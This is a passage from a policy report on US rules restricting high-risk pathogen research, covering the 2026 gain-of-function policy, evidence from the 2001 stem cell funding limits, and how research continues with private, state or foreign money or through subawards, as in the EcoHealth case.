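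The funding agency checks these statements for every proposal it is seriously considering, and it can flag a project that the researcher did not. For a flagged project, the institution must write a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous. Both go to a single government-wide review body, whose members come from fields such as microbiology, biosafety, ethics and law enforcement. The body should normally give its recommendation within 90 days, but an agency can ask for a 30-day review in an emergency or for national security reasons.

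This body is the policy's main answer to the conflict of interest in the 2017 framework. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, wrote in The Wall Street Journal that funding agencies could no longer grade their own homework. That is partly true. Agencies no longer control the only expert review, but they set up the new body together, officials can sit on it, and it makes a recommendation to the agency that wants to fund the work. The Risky Research Review Act, a Senate bill, would create such a board by law within the executive branch to examine federal funding for high-risk research.

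The policy should at least make reviews more visible to the public. In February 2026, GAO found that the health department told other federal bodies, but not the public, how many projects involving higher-risk pathogens it was reviewing. The new body must publish the names of its members and report each year on its recommendations, though it can leave out sensitive details.

After the award, the institution's committee must check each reviewed project at least once a year. If a project later appears to meet the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop at once and notify the agency within 24 hours.

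### Audits and penalties

Most researchers will declare that their work is not dangerous, and the review body may audit a random sample of up to 25 percent of these negative attestations each year. The policy sets no minimum. Even at the maximum rate, a false statement would have a three-in-four chance of not being audited that year, although agency staff might still notice the problem when they read the proposal.

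The heavy penalties make up for some of that. An agency can revoke current funding and bar the offender from federal life-science money for up to five years. It may treat a violation by one scientist as a violation by the university, which could then lose funding for unrelated work. A researcher can also be penalized for failing to recognize that an experiment has become dangerous.

A less obvious provision, which may matter more, requires each award to state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, under which someone who knowingly deceives the government to get money can owe three times the loss. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. In the insulin case in San Francisco, a technician had heard about the uncertified clones months before NIH did. Under the new terms,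 a technician in the same position could have a strong financial reason to report them.

### Work paid for by others

The funding prohibition applies to individual projects, but the duty to report covers the whole institution. Any institution that receives federal life-science funds must look for dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research that it carries out with other money and report it to its main federal funder every year. Agencies must treat the reports as confidential business information where appropriate and pass what they learn to the White House.

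A university could therefore accept a foundation's money for an experiment that the government refuses to fund, provided it reported the work. The policy strongly encourages universities to stop such research but does not order them to. That makes it weaker than the recombinant DNA rules, which bind private projects too. Still, the reports could give the government its first systematic record of such privately funded work, at least at universities.

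Companies and institutes without federal funding have no duty to report. The policy encourages them to set up equivalent oversight, and not doing so may count against them if they later seek a federal grant or contract. A biotechnology company that hopes to sell vaccines to the government might take that seriously, while one with only private customers would have little reason to. According to the policy, "additional statutory action is required" to stop such companies' research as well, and a working group will explore the options.

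### Lists and broad tests

The 2026 policy applies to every biological agent capable of causing harm, instead of relying on a list as the 2012 policy did. Its drafters call this a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), a summary for a federation of biology societies, says the new test centers on the potential consequences of research.

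A list is easy to understand. A scientist can find out in a few minutes whether a virus is on it, and an auditor will reach the same answer. But a list can include only hazards that somebody has already thought of. The virus that causes Covid was unknown until the end of 2019, so no earlier list could have named it. Officials also take a long time to agree on changes to a list. Wolinetz (2024), a former NIH policy official, told a Senate committee that oversight had to be flexible because policy seldom moves as quickly as science.

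A broad test can cover a new hazard as soon as it appears, but researchers may not know whether the test applies to them. Several phrases in the 2026 policy add to this uncertainty. "Potential" research is research that "could potentially" produce a listed outcome and "could result" in serious consequences. The definitions section narrows this somewhat. A project has the potential for an outcome only if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely. Experts could still disagree about whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is trivial when the outcome might be a pandemic.

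Other passages are hard to reconcile with each other. The policy prohibits dangerous research outright, yet it asks reviewers in a footnote to weigh the possible benefit to new treatments against the harm. It lets agencies fund potentially dangerous work if the researchers have a risk mitigation plan, but then defines the plan as "not a plan on how to allow for the performance" of such work. The wording is unclear, but it probably means that scientists must redesign the experiment until it no longer counts as potentially dangerous.

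This vagueness worries people who want strict rules as well as those who don't. Lipsitch, now at Stanford, said that the ways agencies might apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), the Society of Environmental Journalists' extract of the *Science* report. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, said she thought the policy was meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. She also said that scientists often do an experiment because they don't know how it will turn out, a difficulty that better drafting could not remove.

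The American Society for Microbiology objected that the prohibited categories were too broad. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, welcomed the attempt to hold foreign laboratories to American standards but wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training at home instead of prohibiting research, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota. Martonicz (2026) reported in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* that infectious disease experts similarly warned that limits on carefully regulated work could leave the country less prepared for an outbreak.

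Supporters can fairly answer that the earlier, narrower definition sent only three projects to review in five years. They can also argue that if officials must err, they should err toward caution, because a pandemic is far worse than a delayed study. This argument is strong for experiments on flu and coronaviruses, but it is a much weaker justification for the suspensions of tuberculosis and antibody research, where the worst plausible accident is far smaller.

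A clear rule can also have drawbacks. In 2025 NIH called a research network on emerging diseases "unsafe" and ended it. SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026) reports that Congress forced the administration to restore the network for at least another year, but that NIH banned it from hunting for new viruses in wildlife. The ban is easy to understand, but researchers complain that it conflicts with the network's purpose of stopping outbreaks before they become epidemics.

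The best arrangement is probably a list of hazards that automatically trigger review, a broader clause for hazards not on the list, and a reviewer who can quickly tell scientists whether the clause applies. The 2024 policy was close to this, but the executive order superseded it before anyone could see how well it worked.

An agency that wanted to restrict dangerous AI research would have the same choice. It could list specific capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks without human help, and update the list as models improved. Or it could apply its condition to any research that "could potentially" make a model dangerous. The broader condition would go out of date less easily, but it might cover much of ordinary machine learning because useful and harmful skills overlap so much.

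### Where things stood in December 2026

Much of the new system is not yet in place. The main deadlines below run from July 20, the day the White House approved the policy.

| Due | Task | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 18, 2026 (90 days) | Agencies set up the single review body | No public announcement |
| November 17, 2026 (120 days) | Agencies issue guidance to institutions, and officials publish a list of foreign entities of concern | No sign of either |
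| January 16, 2027 (180 days) | Institutions set up review committees and train researchers, and agencies add the terms to awards | Not yet due |

Counting from the July 28 release adds only eight days to each date. The policy also gives agencies two different deadlines for issuing guidance, 180 days in its opening pages and 120 in a later section. NIH committed itself to the shorter period in its *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a page that tracks new research rules, still had the policy on its watchlist and advised institutions to keep looking out for guidance.

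NIH can move faster than this. The White House issued its policy on screening synthetic DNA orders on November 5, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), and NIH published guidance eight days later. The policy mainly requires grantees to buy from approved suppliers, which is much easier to explain than a test of what an experiment might do.

The delay most affects the scientists whose projects NIH suspended in 2025. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension will end only when the guidance and the review body are both in place, so some of these scientists have now waited well over a year for a decision. New proposals in the "potential" category are also stalled because they need a recommendation from a body that does not appear to exist yet. Research on in vitro fertilization stalled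 in the same way after the Ethics Advisory Board lapsed in 1980.

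## Where the work goes when public money is withdrawn: embryonic stem cells

The pathogen projects that NIH suspended in 2025 are too few and too recent to show whether restricted work continues with other money. The evidence from stem cell research is much clearer. Human embryonic stem cells come from early embryos and can become any type of cell in the body, so scientists hope to use them to study disease and replace damaged tissue. From 2001 to 2009, the US government refused to fund research on newly created supplies of these cells but left the research legal. The policy took effect on a known date and surprised many scientists, and several research teams have since compared what the field published before and after it.

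### The rule of August 2001

James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, using money from Geron, a biotechnology company, because the Dickey Amendment ruled out federal money. The cells keep dividing in the laboratory, and a line, which is a population grown from one embryo, can supply many laboratories for years. NIH invited proposals in August 2000, relying on the 1999 legal opinion that the amendment did not cover research on existing lines. Clinton left office before NIH had made any grants, and the new administration put the proposals on hold.

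On August 9, 2001, George W. Bush announced his own policy. According to NIH, a line had to meet three criteria to qualify for federal money:

1. work on creating it, which begins with the destruction of the embryo, had started before 9:00 p.m. Eastern time that day;
2. the embryo was one that somebody had created for reproduction and no longer needed;
3. the donors had given informed consent and had received no financial inducement.

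According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001), Bush reasoned that for these lines "the life and death decision has already been made", so research on them would not encourage anyone to destroy more embryos. Companies, donors and states could still fund work on any line, even at a university with federal grants, but a laboratory that used both federal and other money had to keep the two strictly separate.

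The White House counted more than 60 existing lines, but only 21 were usable, according to *Power-Laws and the Use of Pluripotent Stem Cell Lines*. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, add that contact with mouse cells had contaminated most of the early lines, which made them poor candidates for treating patients. Still, the shortage may have mattered less for basic research than critics thought. Scientists in the United States and elsewhere did most of their work with a handful of the oldest lines, and they kept preferring some of those lines after the restriction ended.

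The White House later stressed in a fact sheet, correctly, that Bush was the first president to fund this research. His policy is hard to classify because it increased federal funding from its level in 2000 but was more restrictive than scientists had expected under Clinton's guidelines. By 2005 the federal government was spending about $24 million a year on human embryonic stem cells, out of roughly $550 million for stem cell research of every kind.

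Barack Obama repealed the policy on March 9, 2009, and NIH approved the first newer lines that December. The Dickey Amendment remained in force, so federal grants could now pay for research on new lines but still could not pay for making them.

### How much work disappeared

Science was spreading to other countries regardless of the policy, so counting American papers before and after 2001 could not show what the policy did. Furman and colleagues instead used research on RNA interference, a way of switching off individual genes, to estimate what would have happened without the policy. American scientists had pioneered both that field and stem cell research in 1998. Biologists found the two about equally exciting, laboratories rarely worked on both, and the government put no special limits on RNA interference.

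Their method, known as difference-in-differences, is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Suppose American scientists wrote half the papers in both fields before 2001, and that their share then fell to 45 percent in RNA interference and 30 percent in stem cells. The five-point fall in RNA interference is an estimate of how much the American share of either field would have fallen because of the spread of science alone. Subtracting it from the 20-point fall in stem cells leaves 15 points as the estimated effect of the policy. This estimate depends on the assumption that, without the policy, the American share would have changed by the same amount in both fields.

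Furman and colleagues started from 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells, listed in a 2001 NIH report, and 51 on RNA interference. For each year up to 2007, they counted the American papers citing this work separately from the rest.

American work building on the founding stem cell papers was 35 to 40 percent below the expected level. Most of the loss fell in the first three years. The shortfall was 51 percent in 2001 and reached 60 percent in 2003, then narrowed to about a third in 2004 and 21 percent in 2007. The 2007 estimate is too imprecise to show whether the work had fully recovered by then.

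The policy can explain very little of the drop in 2001, because Bush announced it in August and a paper usually appears six months to a year after a project begins. Furman and colleagues blame the uncertainty that followed the 2000 election, when nobody knew whether federal money would come at all. They accept that uncertainty, more than the final rule, may also have discouraged research in the following years. Their estimates also call for caution, because American output was already about 36 percent below normal in 1999, before the election and the policy, though it was nearly back to normal in 2000.

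The result also depends on the comparison field. When Furman and colleagues used other stem cell research, which uses adult or animal cells, instead of RNA interference, they found an American shortfall of 36 percent in 2002 and 2003 and none afterwards. They distrust this comparison because a scientist who lost interest in human embryonic cells could easily switch to mouse cells. But such switching should have raised American output in the comparison field and made the shortfall look larger. The dispute may have discouraged American stem cell research in general, or RNA interference may have been an unusually strong field for the United States, in which case comparing against it overstates the shortfall.

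At the 25 leading research universities, output fell by about 33 percent on average and had almost fully recovered by the end of the period. At other American institutions, it fell by 46 percent and only partly recovered. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dipped in 2001 but not afterward, while papers by Americans alone fell much further.

### A study that found no overall effect

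Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*. They found 1,847 papers about human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010 in a large database, and American scientists accounted for 34 percent of them. The American share was also 34 percent in RNA interference, and 31 percent in other stem cell research going back to 1980. They concluded that, after an early lag, the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American work.

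Part of the disagreement comes from the dates. Only 42 of these papers appeared in the five years after Thomson's discovery, so the worst years in the earlier study add almost nothing to the decade's total. Vakili and colleagues also had data for three later years, when American research had largely recovered and, from 2009, the restriction was gone.

The two teams also counted different papers. Furman and colleagues counted papers that cited Thomson's discovery, including related research that used no human embryonic cells. That gave them far more papers from the early years, but some had little to do with the restricted work. Vakili and colleagues counted only papers on the subject itself. Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, likewise saw no decline in the American contribution, and they call the right way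 to measure the policy's effect "a matter of debate".

Vakili and colleagues divided other countries into those with "flexible" policies on embryonic stem cells and those where laws or strong cultural norms constrained the work.

| Where the authors worked | Human embryonic stem cells, 1999–2010 | Other stem cell research, 1999–2010 | RNA interference, 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
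| Countries with flexible policies | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries that constrained the work | 11% | 28% | 25% |

Constrained countries such as Germany and Japan did much less embryonic stem cell research than their general strength in biology would suggest, which left a larger share for everyone else. Among the other countries, American scientists wrote about 39 percent of embryonic stem cell papers, 40 percent of those on other stem cells and 48 percent of those on RNA interference. The United States kept pace with its unrestricted rivals relative to other stem cell work, but fell well behind them relative to RNA interference.

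That is very close to what Furman and colleagues found when they changed their comparison field. Both studies found a sharp early loss and a strong recovery. They differ on whether a moderate loss remained at the end of the decade, and we can't settle that from the data without a better idea of how large the American share should have been.

### The work the government refused to support

A total can also hide a change in the kind of research. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, sorted 993 papers from 1998 to 2008 by topic. Most were about differentiation, in which stem cells turn into nerve, heart or other cells, and others were about medical uses. Only 94 were about derivation, the step that destroys embryos, in which researchers make and maintain new stem cell lines.

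The American share of derivation papers fell from 25 percent in 1998–2001 to 14 percent in 2002–2005, then rose to 27 percent in 2006–2008. Over the same periods, the American share of differentiation papers rose steadily from 25 to 33 percent. China and Britain each gained almost 17 percentage points in derivation as the American share fell. This pattern fits the policy well, because scientists with federal grants could still study how the approved lines developed but had little use for a new line that they could not study with those grants.

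The numbers are small, though. The 14 percent represents five American papers out of 36, and four more would have kept the share at 25 percent. The Dickey Amendment had also already barred federal funding for deriving stem cell lines. The 2001 policy made new lines unusable in federally funded research, which gave anyone else in the country less reason to derive them.

Vakili and colleagues point out that derivation was such a small part of the field that its decline barely affected the total. This is mildly encouraging for a funder worried about one hazardous procedure, because the restriction may have had its strongest effect on the work it targeted and done less damage to nearby research. But the effect lasted about four years, and foreign laboratories made more lines while American ones made fewer.

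### Donors, states and foreign partners

Private donors were among the first to replace the missing federal money. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million for it by 2006. Johns Hopkins, Stanford, Cornell and several other institutions each received private pledges of more than $10 million. Precise totals do not exist, but Furman and colleagues estimate from public pledges and company spending that private funding roughly equaled federal funding for this research in the years after 2001. Private money explains much of the gap between leading universities and the rest, because universities with rich alumni and famous medical schools could ask donors to pay for a controversial laboratory, which less well-known universities usually could not do.

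The states acted on a larger scale but more slowly. In 2004 Californians approved Proposition 71, which allowed the state to sell $3 billion in bonds to fund stem cell research. In *Human embryonic stem cell research and Proposition 71*, Burgin (2016) describes it as a response to Bush's limits and the most expansive medical research program any state had funded. Connecticut, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York also provided funding. In 2007 the states together provided $250 million for human embryonic stem cell research, nearly three times the $88 million that NIH spent on it in fiscal year 2008.

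Most state money came too late to have started the field's recovery, though people often credit the states with rescuing it. American output began to recover in 2004. New Jersey was the first state to pay for research projects, in December 2005, and by 2007 only a small part of the funds that states had approved had become research grants. Support from donors and foreign colleagues is a more likely explanation for the first years of the recovery.

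The effect of state money appears more clearly in later years. Vakili and colleagues compared states that began funding in 2005 or 2006 with states that never did. Publications in the two groups followed similar trends until about 2007, when they rose steeply in the first group and declined in the second. California ended up with 30 percent of American papers and Massachusetts with 12 percent. Both states were already strong in biology and would have led the field anyway, but the timing of the split suggests the money made a difference.

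For opponents of embryo research, this was a mixed result at best. The national compromise kept federal money out of work on new lines, but it also helped bring several other governments into the field. California taxpayers funded a much larger program than the federal one, and their money could pay for making new lines as well as studying them.

Foreign partnership was the third route. Almost 30 percent of the American papers that Vakili and colleagues identified had a foreign co-author. American stem cell scientists worked with colleagues in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as with colleagues in constrained ones, compared with 1.5 times in the comparison fields. The pattern was strongest for derivation, where the restriction was tightest. Moon and Cho found foreign co-authors on 70 percent of American derivation papers, but on only 37 percent of differentiation papers and 23 percent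 of RNA interference papers. The foreign partner could make the new line with local money while the Americans contributed the parts of the project they could fund at home.

Some governments also saw American reluctance as an opportunity. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people working on regenerative medicine said it gave their countries a real chance to matter in the field. A country that withdraws from risky research for safety reasons could encourage the same response, and would then have less say over how carefully others did the work.

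### What companies did

Private money was free of the restriction, but Huang and Jong (2014), in *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization*, found that American companies cut back at first instead of filling the gap that federal funders left. They tracked cell therapies, treatments that put living cells into a patient, as companies moved them into development. American companies started 26 such projects in 2002 and ten in 2005, while the number started by foreign companies rose from five to 24. American companies were ahead again by 2006.

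American projects also failed more often for a time. Of those that began between 2001 and 2003, 92 percent ended without reaching the market or finding another company to take them over, compared with 85 percent of foreign projects. American projects had failed slightly less often than foreign ones before 2001, and they failed less often again after 2004. Huang and Jong found no lasting effect on failure rates.

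Jong's explanation is that companies take public funding as a sign of where a field is going. In *How public money for science leads to new medicines*, Benda's (2019) account of the research, Jong argues that public investment gives companies long-term confidence, and that a new therapy also depends on investors, equipment makers and partners for clinical trials. If some of them lose interest, the rest find it harder to succeed. Universities also supply ideas. American universities took part in 16 percent of the licensing and research deals in cell therapy in 1998–2000, 10 percent in 2001–2003 and 16 percent in 2004–2007.

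This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on scientific papers. Most cell therapies were unrelated to the restriction, and more than a third of the American projects used the patient's own cells, which cannot be embryonic. The difference in failure rates rests on 52 American projects and 27 foreign ones, so two more foreign failures would have erased it. The timing is also strange, because American companies started many projects in 2002, when university research was near its lowest point, and few in 2005, when it was recovering. An ordinary slump in American biotechnology investment could have produced a similar pattern.

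Even so, the study is a reason not to assume that private money will replace public money whenever it is withdrawn. In a young field with no products, companies may need public research before they have anything to invest in. Companies in a field where they already have customers and their own researchers need that support much less.

### Countries that restricted the research by law

Countries that restricted the research itself produced 11 percent of the world's human embryonic stem cell papers, less than half their share in either comparison field. The United States, which restricted funding, had at least as large a share of these papers as it had in the comparison fields. This is a rough comparison of the two kinds of limit.

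Germany is the most useful comparison because its rule resembled Bush's in substance, letting scientists study existing lines but not derive new ones. But the German limits were law and applied regardless of who paid, so no donor or regional government could legally finance the forbidden work there as Harvard's donors and California's voters did in the United States. Germany produced 4 percent of embryonic stem cell papers, half its share of other stem cell research.

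This suggests that bans reduce research more than funding rules do, as expected, since a ban closes the domestic routes that a funding rule leaves open. But we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference was due to the law, because countries don't adopt bans at random. Where many people object to embryo research, fewer scientists may want to do it, fewer universities may welcome it and fewer donors may fund it, even without a ban. Vakili and colleagues also counted strong cultural norms as constraints, so their figures combine the effect of the laws with that of the attitudes behind them.

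Vakili and colleagues also had to use judgment in classifying countries, and they gave each country one label for the whole period even if its rules changed. They call Japan constrained, for example, while Moon and Cho put it in their permissive group. Excluding Japan changes the overall pattern little. The remaining constrained countries account for about 7 percent of embryonic stem cell papers, compared with 19 percent of those on other stem cells and 15 percent of those on RNA interference. But if Japan was permissive, something other than a ban must have caused its low output.

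The United States was also unusual in having wealthy universities, a tradition of large private gifts and states rich enough to run their own research programs. A funding restriction in a smaller country, where one national agency pays for nearly everything, might have cut research almost as much as a legal ban. Bans do not stop all research either. German scientists contributed to papers on deriving stem cell lines by working with partners abroad, much as Americans did.

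### How private money changes research

The stem cell restriction was one episode in a small and famous field. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) looked more broadly at what happens to university researchers when federal money for their specialty suddenly shrinks. It linked payroll and grant records from 22 American universities for 2001 to 2017 to patents, biomedical publications and tax data. The study identified 61 federal programs whose budgets dropped by at least 40 percent in one year and later recovered. It again used difference-in-differences, comparing about 1,300 people who had depended on those programs with 16,700 whose programs had no such cut.

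A temporary cut to a program had lasting effects on its researchers. Their federal funding fell by about 28 percent and their total funding by 14 percent, so other sources made up part of the loss. In fields that received any private money, private funding rose by 29 percent. The effects were concentrated among researchers whose last award was at least two years old, who were more likely to need a new one. A new funding condition would probably also take effect gradually, as researchers came to need new awards.

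What the researchers produced also changed:

- They published about 15 percent fewer papers, and the missing ones were mainly basic research and papers in influential journals.
- Their chance of being named on a patent in a given year roughly doubled, from a low base of 0.23 percent, but the extra patents tended to be less important.
- Their chance of starting a high-technology company fell by about 80 percent, also from 0.23 percent a year.

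Babina and colleagues attribute much of this to the terms of the money. A federal grant usually leaves researchers free to publish their results or build a company on them. A corporate sponsor normally asks for a contract giving it broad rights over whatever they discover. Among patents from this research owned by private companies, more than 40 percent belonged to the company that had funded the work, compared with the 1.6 percent expected by chance.

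The publication result is the least certain of the three because the year-by-year estimates are noisy and the data cover only biomedicine. The cuts were also not aimed at dangerous research. Agencies often made them because another program needed the money, so no angry donors or state governments replaced it, whereas they did for stem cells.

A shift from public to private funding can both help and hinder a government that wants to restrict hazardous research. If results stay inside a company, fewer people can misuse them. But officials and other scientists also learn less about what the laboratory is doing, and officials lose their say over its safeguards. The recombinant DNA rules avoided part of this problem because they applied to whole institutions. The stem cell policy applied to individual projects, so it didn't cover work funded by donors.

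Withdrawing money can permanently shrink a field if the funder is large enough and doesn't return. Between 1945 and 1970, the Defense Department was the most important funder of university research in the physical sciences and engineering. Political pressure then led to cuts of nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s, and the funding never fully recovered. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) finds that universities in the affected fields lost scientists, trained fewer PhDs and produced less research. Young scientists who had relied on the department's funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave academia, and many went to work in industry.

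## How conditions are got round

A recipient circumvents a funding condition when it keeps its public money while the restricted work goes ahead outside the condition. The donors and states that paid for stem cell research after 2001 were not doing this, because the federal policy openly allowed them to fund it. Circumvention can be lawful if the wording leaves a gap, and in several of the best-known cases people still disagree about whether a condition was breached. An organisation can avoid the conditions most easily by taking no public money.

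### Never taking public money

US fertility research moved to private centers after 1980, when the Ethics Advisory Board lapsed and federal funding became impossible. As Cook-Deegan explains, centers that received no federal money for research on people also did not have to follow the federal regulations on consent and ethical review. By 1997 most research on in vitro fertilization was taking place at such centers, outside the scientific mainstream.

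Mother Jones' *Regulating the Researchers* (1998) describes one of the scientists involved, Jamie Grifo, who headed reproductive endocrinology at New York University's medical center and had perfected a way of testing embryos for genetic disease before implantation. He paid for his research with fees from the fertility clinic he ran, and kept quiet about it to avoid a backlash from opponents of abortion. Grifo did not charge patients for experimental techniques, but many of his colleagues did, so what they studied depended partly on what patients would buy. Clinics that financed their own experiments avoided NIH's expert review, which at the time rejected about 70 percent of proposals, and its expectation that grantees publish their findings.

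None of this was illegal. In 1992 Congress required fertility clinics to report their success rates, but it did not make them seek approval for experiments.

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 instead made it a crime to create or use a human embryo outside the body without a license, regardless of who paid for the work. A national authority inspects clinics and decides which research may go ahead. A similar American law would have covered every clinic, including Grifo's, which no condition on NIH grants could do.

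A licensing law can cover privately funded work, but it applies only within the country's borders. Cook-Deegan recounts the case of a woman who wanted to conceive with sperm that doctors had taken from her husband while he was in a coma. He had not given the written consent that the law required, and Parliament had written limits into the statute that the licensing authority could not waive. The sperm was therefore exported to another European country, and she was treated there.

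Research can escape a government's funding conditions when it is privately financed and done abroad, as the synthesis of horsepox shows. In January 2018 the virologist David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta, in Canada, published an account of how they had made the virus, a relative of smallpox that scientists believe is extinct in nature. Tonix, an American drug company that hoped to develop a vaccine, had financed the work. Critics said that publishing it would help anyone who wanted to re-create smallpox. Evans himself, rather than a regulator, had disclosed the experiment, telling a World Health Organization committee about it in late 2016. *Science* reported it the following summer.

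Nobody was punished, and there were no obvious grounds for punishing anyone. The July 2026 US policy counts the re-creation of an extinct agent as a dangerous outcome, but it would not stop a company without federal funding from paying a foreign laboratory to do the same today. Preventing that would take a law in the laboratory's country that requires approval for the experiment regardless of who pays.

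### Splitting the budget

Scientists who want to do restricted work without losing their grants have to keep it separate from the work the grants fund. Under Bush's stem cell policy, this often meant building a duplicate laboratory. Wilkie's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* gives the example of the Salk Institute in San Diego, where Fred Gage studied how embryonic stem cells become brain cells. Research that the government would not fund required private donations and a separate laboratory with its own staff, equipment and supplies. Gage said he was limiting his effort in the field because the arrangements took time and resources away from other work.

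Researchers could obey the rule by setting up a duplicate laboratory. This satisfied the policy's moral aim but would have been useless as a safety measure, because the same people could do the same experiment in the next room with different equipment. A condition on the whole institution would have prevented this, but it would also have ended the compromise that left privately funded embryo research alone.

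A laboratory must duplicate more if the condition covers the things a grant has bought as well as the grant itself. For embryo research, the government chose this broader reading. Callahan (1997), an assistant secretary at the health department, wrote to grantee institutions that NIH could make no awards for the banned work, "nor may an investigator use NIH resources for such purposes". On that reading, a scientist could not use a microscope bought with an NIH grant to study embryos, even if a donor paid for everything else.

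The letter came shortly after a case that was apparently about this kind of overlap. NIH had cut off funding for Mark Hughes, a geneticist, when it learned that some of his embryo research might have overlapped with work it was paying for. When Cook-Deegan wrote about the case later in 1997, the government had still not said publicly what the overlap was, and he could not tell whether Hughes had broken the rule.

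Boston University faced a similar question in October 2022, with a very different result. Its scientists had given the original Covid virus the spike protein of the Omicron variant and infected mice unusually sensitive to the disease. The hybrid killed 80 percent of the mice, while the original virus had killed 100 percent in earlier research. After a British newspaper reported that scientists had created a deadly new strain, an NIH official said the university should have discussed the experiments with the agency beforehand.

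The director of the Boston University laboratory said it had not needed to clear the study with NIH because the university had paid for the work itself (Branswell, 2022, *BU lab wasn't required to clear potentially controversial study with NIH*). The university's biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had both approved it. The Hill's *NIH looking into Boston University's COVID-19 research* reported that NIH confirmed it had neither reviewed the experiments nor issued awards for them, but was still looking into whether its rules applied.

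The difficulty was that the scientists' paper acknowledged five NIH grants. Lauer (2022), the NIH official in charge of outside research, wrote to ask the university why, and gave it five days to answer. Waters (2022), who oversaw research at the university, went through the grants one by one:

- One had helped pay for a system for making variants of the virus, which the team had built for a different study and then reused.
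- Another had gone to a research center in Florida that developed a related technique. Boston University had received none of that money.
- A third had supported a program under which the team engineered human cells for other scientists to share, and some of those cells went into the new study.
- The remaining two had bought laboratory instruments that the team used.

Waters concluded that the scientists had been right to mention the instruments but should not have cited the other three grants, because the new research did not arise directly from them or fall within their scope. The university said it would ask for a corrected acknowledgment. The dispute does not seem to have led to any penalty.

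Waters may well have been right about the citation rules, but her answer shows how much a project can depend on public money without counting as publicly funded. NIH's own definition of a grant's scope, which Lauer quoted, includes the tools and technologies needed to meet the grant's objectives. It is less clear what happens when a scientist uses such a tool for something else. The recombinant DNA rules once covered any experiment with molecules made with federal research money, and a similar clause would have brought the Boston study under NIH's authority. The milder July 2026 policy asks institutions to report privately funded work that meets its definition of dangerous or potentially dangerous research.

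The acknowledgments also allowed NIH to trace the connection. Callahan's 1997 letter had reminded institutions, on the same page, of the embryo ban and of the duty to credit federal support, which makes sense because honest acknowledgments are an easy way to find out where public money has gone. After the dispute, Boston University promised to give its researchers clearer guidance on which grants to cite. If scientists respond by citing fewer grants, the next such case will be harder to spot.

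### Passing the money on

A grantee can pay another organization to do part of a project, an arrangement called a subaward. The grant's conditions also apply to this subrecipient, and the grantee has to make sure it meets them. But the agency has no direct agreement with the subrecipient, so it depends on the grantee for information.

The most thoroughly investigated example involves EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied how diseases pass from wildlife to people. In 2014 NIH gave it a grant for research on bat coronaviruses, and it passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The case is famous because some people suspect that the Covid pandemic began at that institute, a question that remains unresolved. EcoHealth was sanctioned for how it had handled its reports and records, and the sanctions did not depend on where the pandemic began.

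According to HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025), which explains the health department's decision to debar EcoHealth, some of the experiments combined parts of different coronaviruses. From November 2016, a special term in the grant required EcoHealth to stop experiments with any of these hybrids that grew more than ten times as much as its parent strain, and to give NIH the data. NIH left the term out of the 2017 award by mistake. The 2018 version required immediate notice but no longer required EcoHealth to stop.

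EcoHealth's report on the project's fifth year was due at the end of September 2019. It arrived in August 2021, after NIH had asked for it, and described an experiment that seemed to have exceeded the tenfold limit. EcoHealth replied that it had already described the experiment in the previous year's report. NIH's experts compared the two accounts, decided they probably concerned different experiments and asked for the original laboratory notebooks.

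EcoHealth did not have the notebooks NIH requested, so it forwarded the request to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, but never received them. NIH then found that the subaward agreement lacked a clause, required by federal rules, giving EcoHealth and auditors access to the institute's records.

EcoHealth also said it had missed the deadline because the reporting system had locked it out. The system's logs showed no lockout and recorded visits on 72 days over the two years in question. In a 2021 email, EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, gave another reason, that the group had assumed it did not need to file the report once NIH had renewed the grant.

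NIH also made mistakes. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) examined three grants worth about $8.0 million, of which EcoHealth had passed $1.8 million to eight other organizations. The auditors found that NIH took nearly two years to follow up on the missing report. NIH had also ended the grant in April 2020 without following its own procedures, and had to reinstate it that July. The auditors did not assess whether the virus had grown too much.

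Omitting the clause was a clear breach, but including it might have changed little. The auditors noted that the Wuhan institute had cooperated with EcoHealth's monitoring for several years and stopped only after the Covid outbreak. A contractual right to see notebooks is of little use if the laboratory refuses and no American court can compel it. A better rule would make the subrecipient hand over copies during the work, while it still hopes for the next payment. NIH adopted such a rule in 2023, requiring foreign subrecipients to give the grantee access to copies of their notebooks and data at least once a year.

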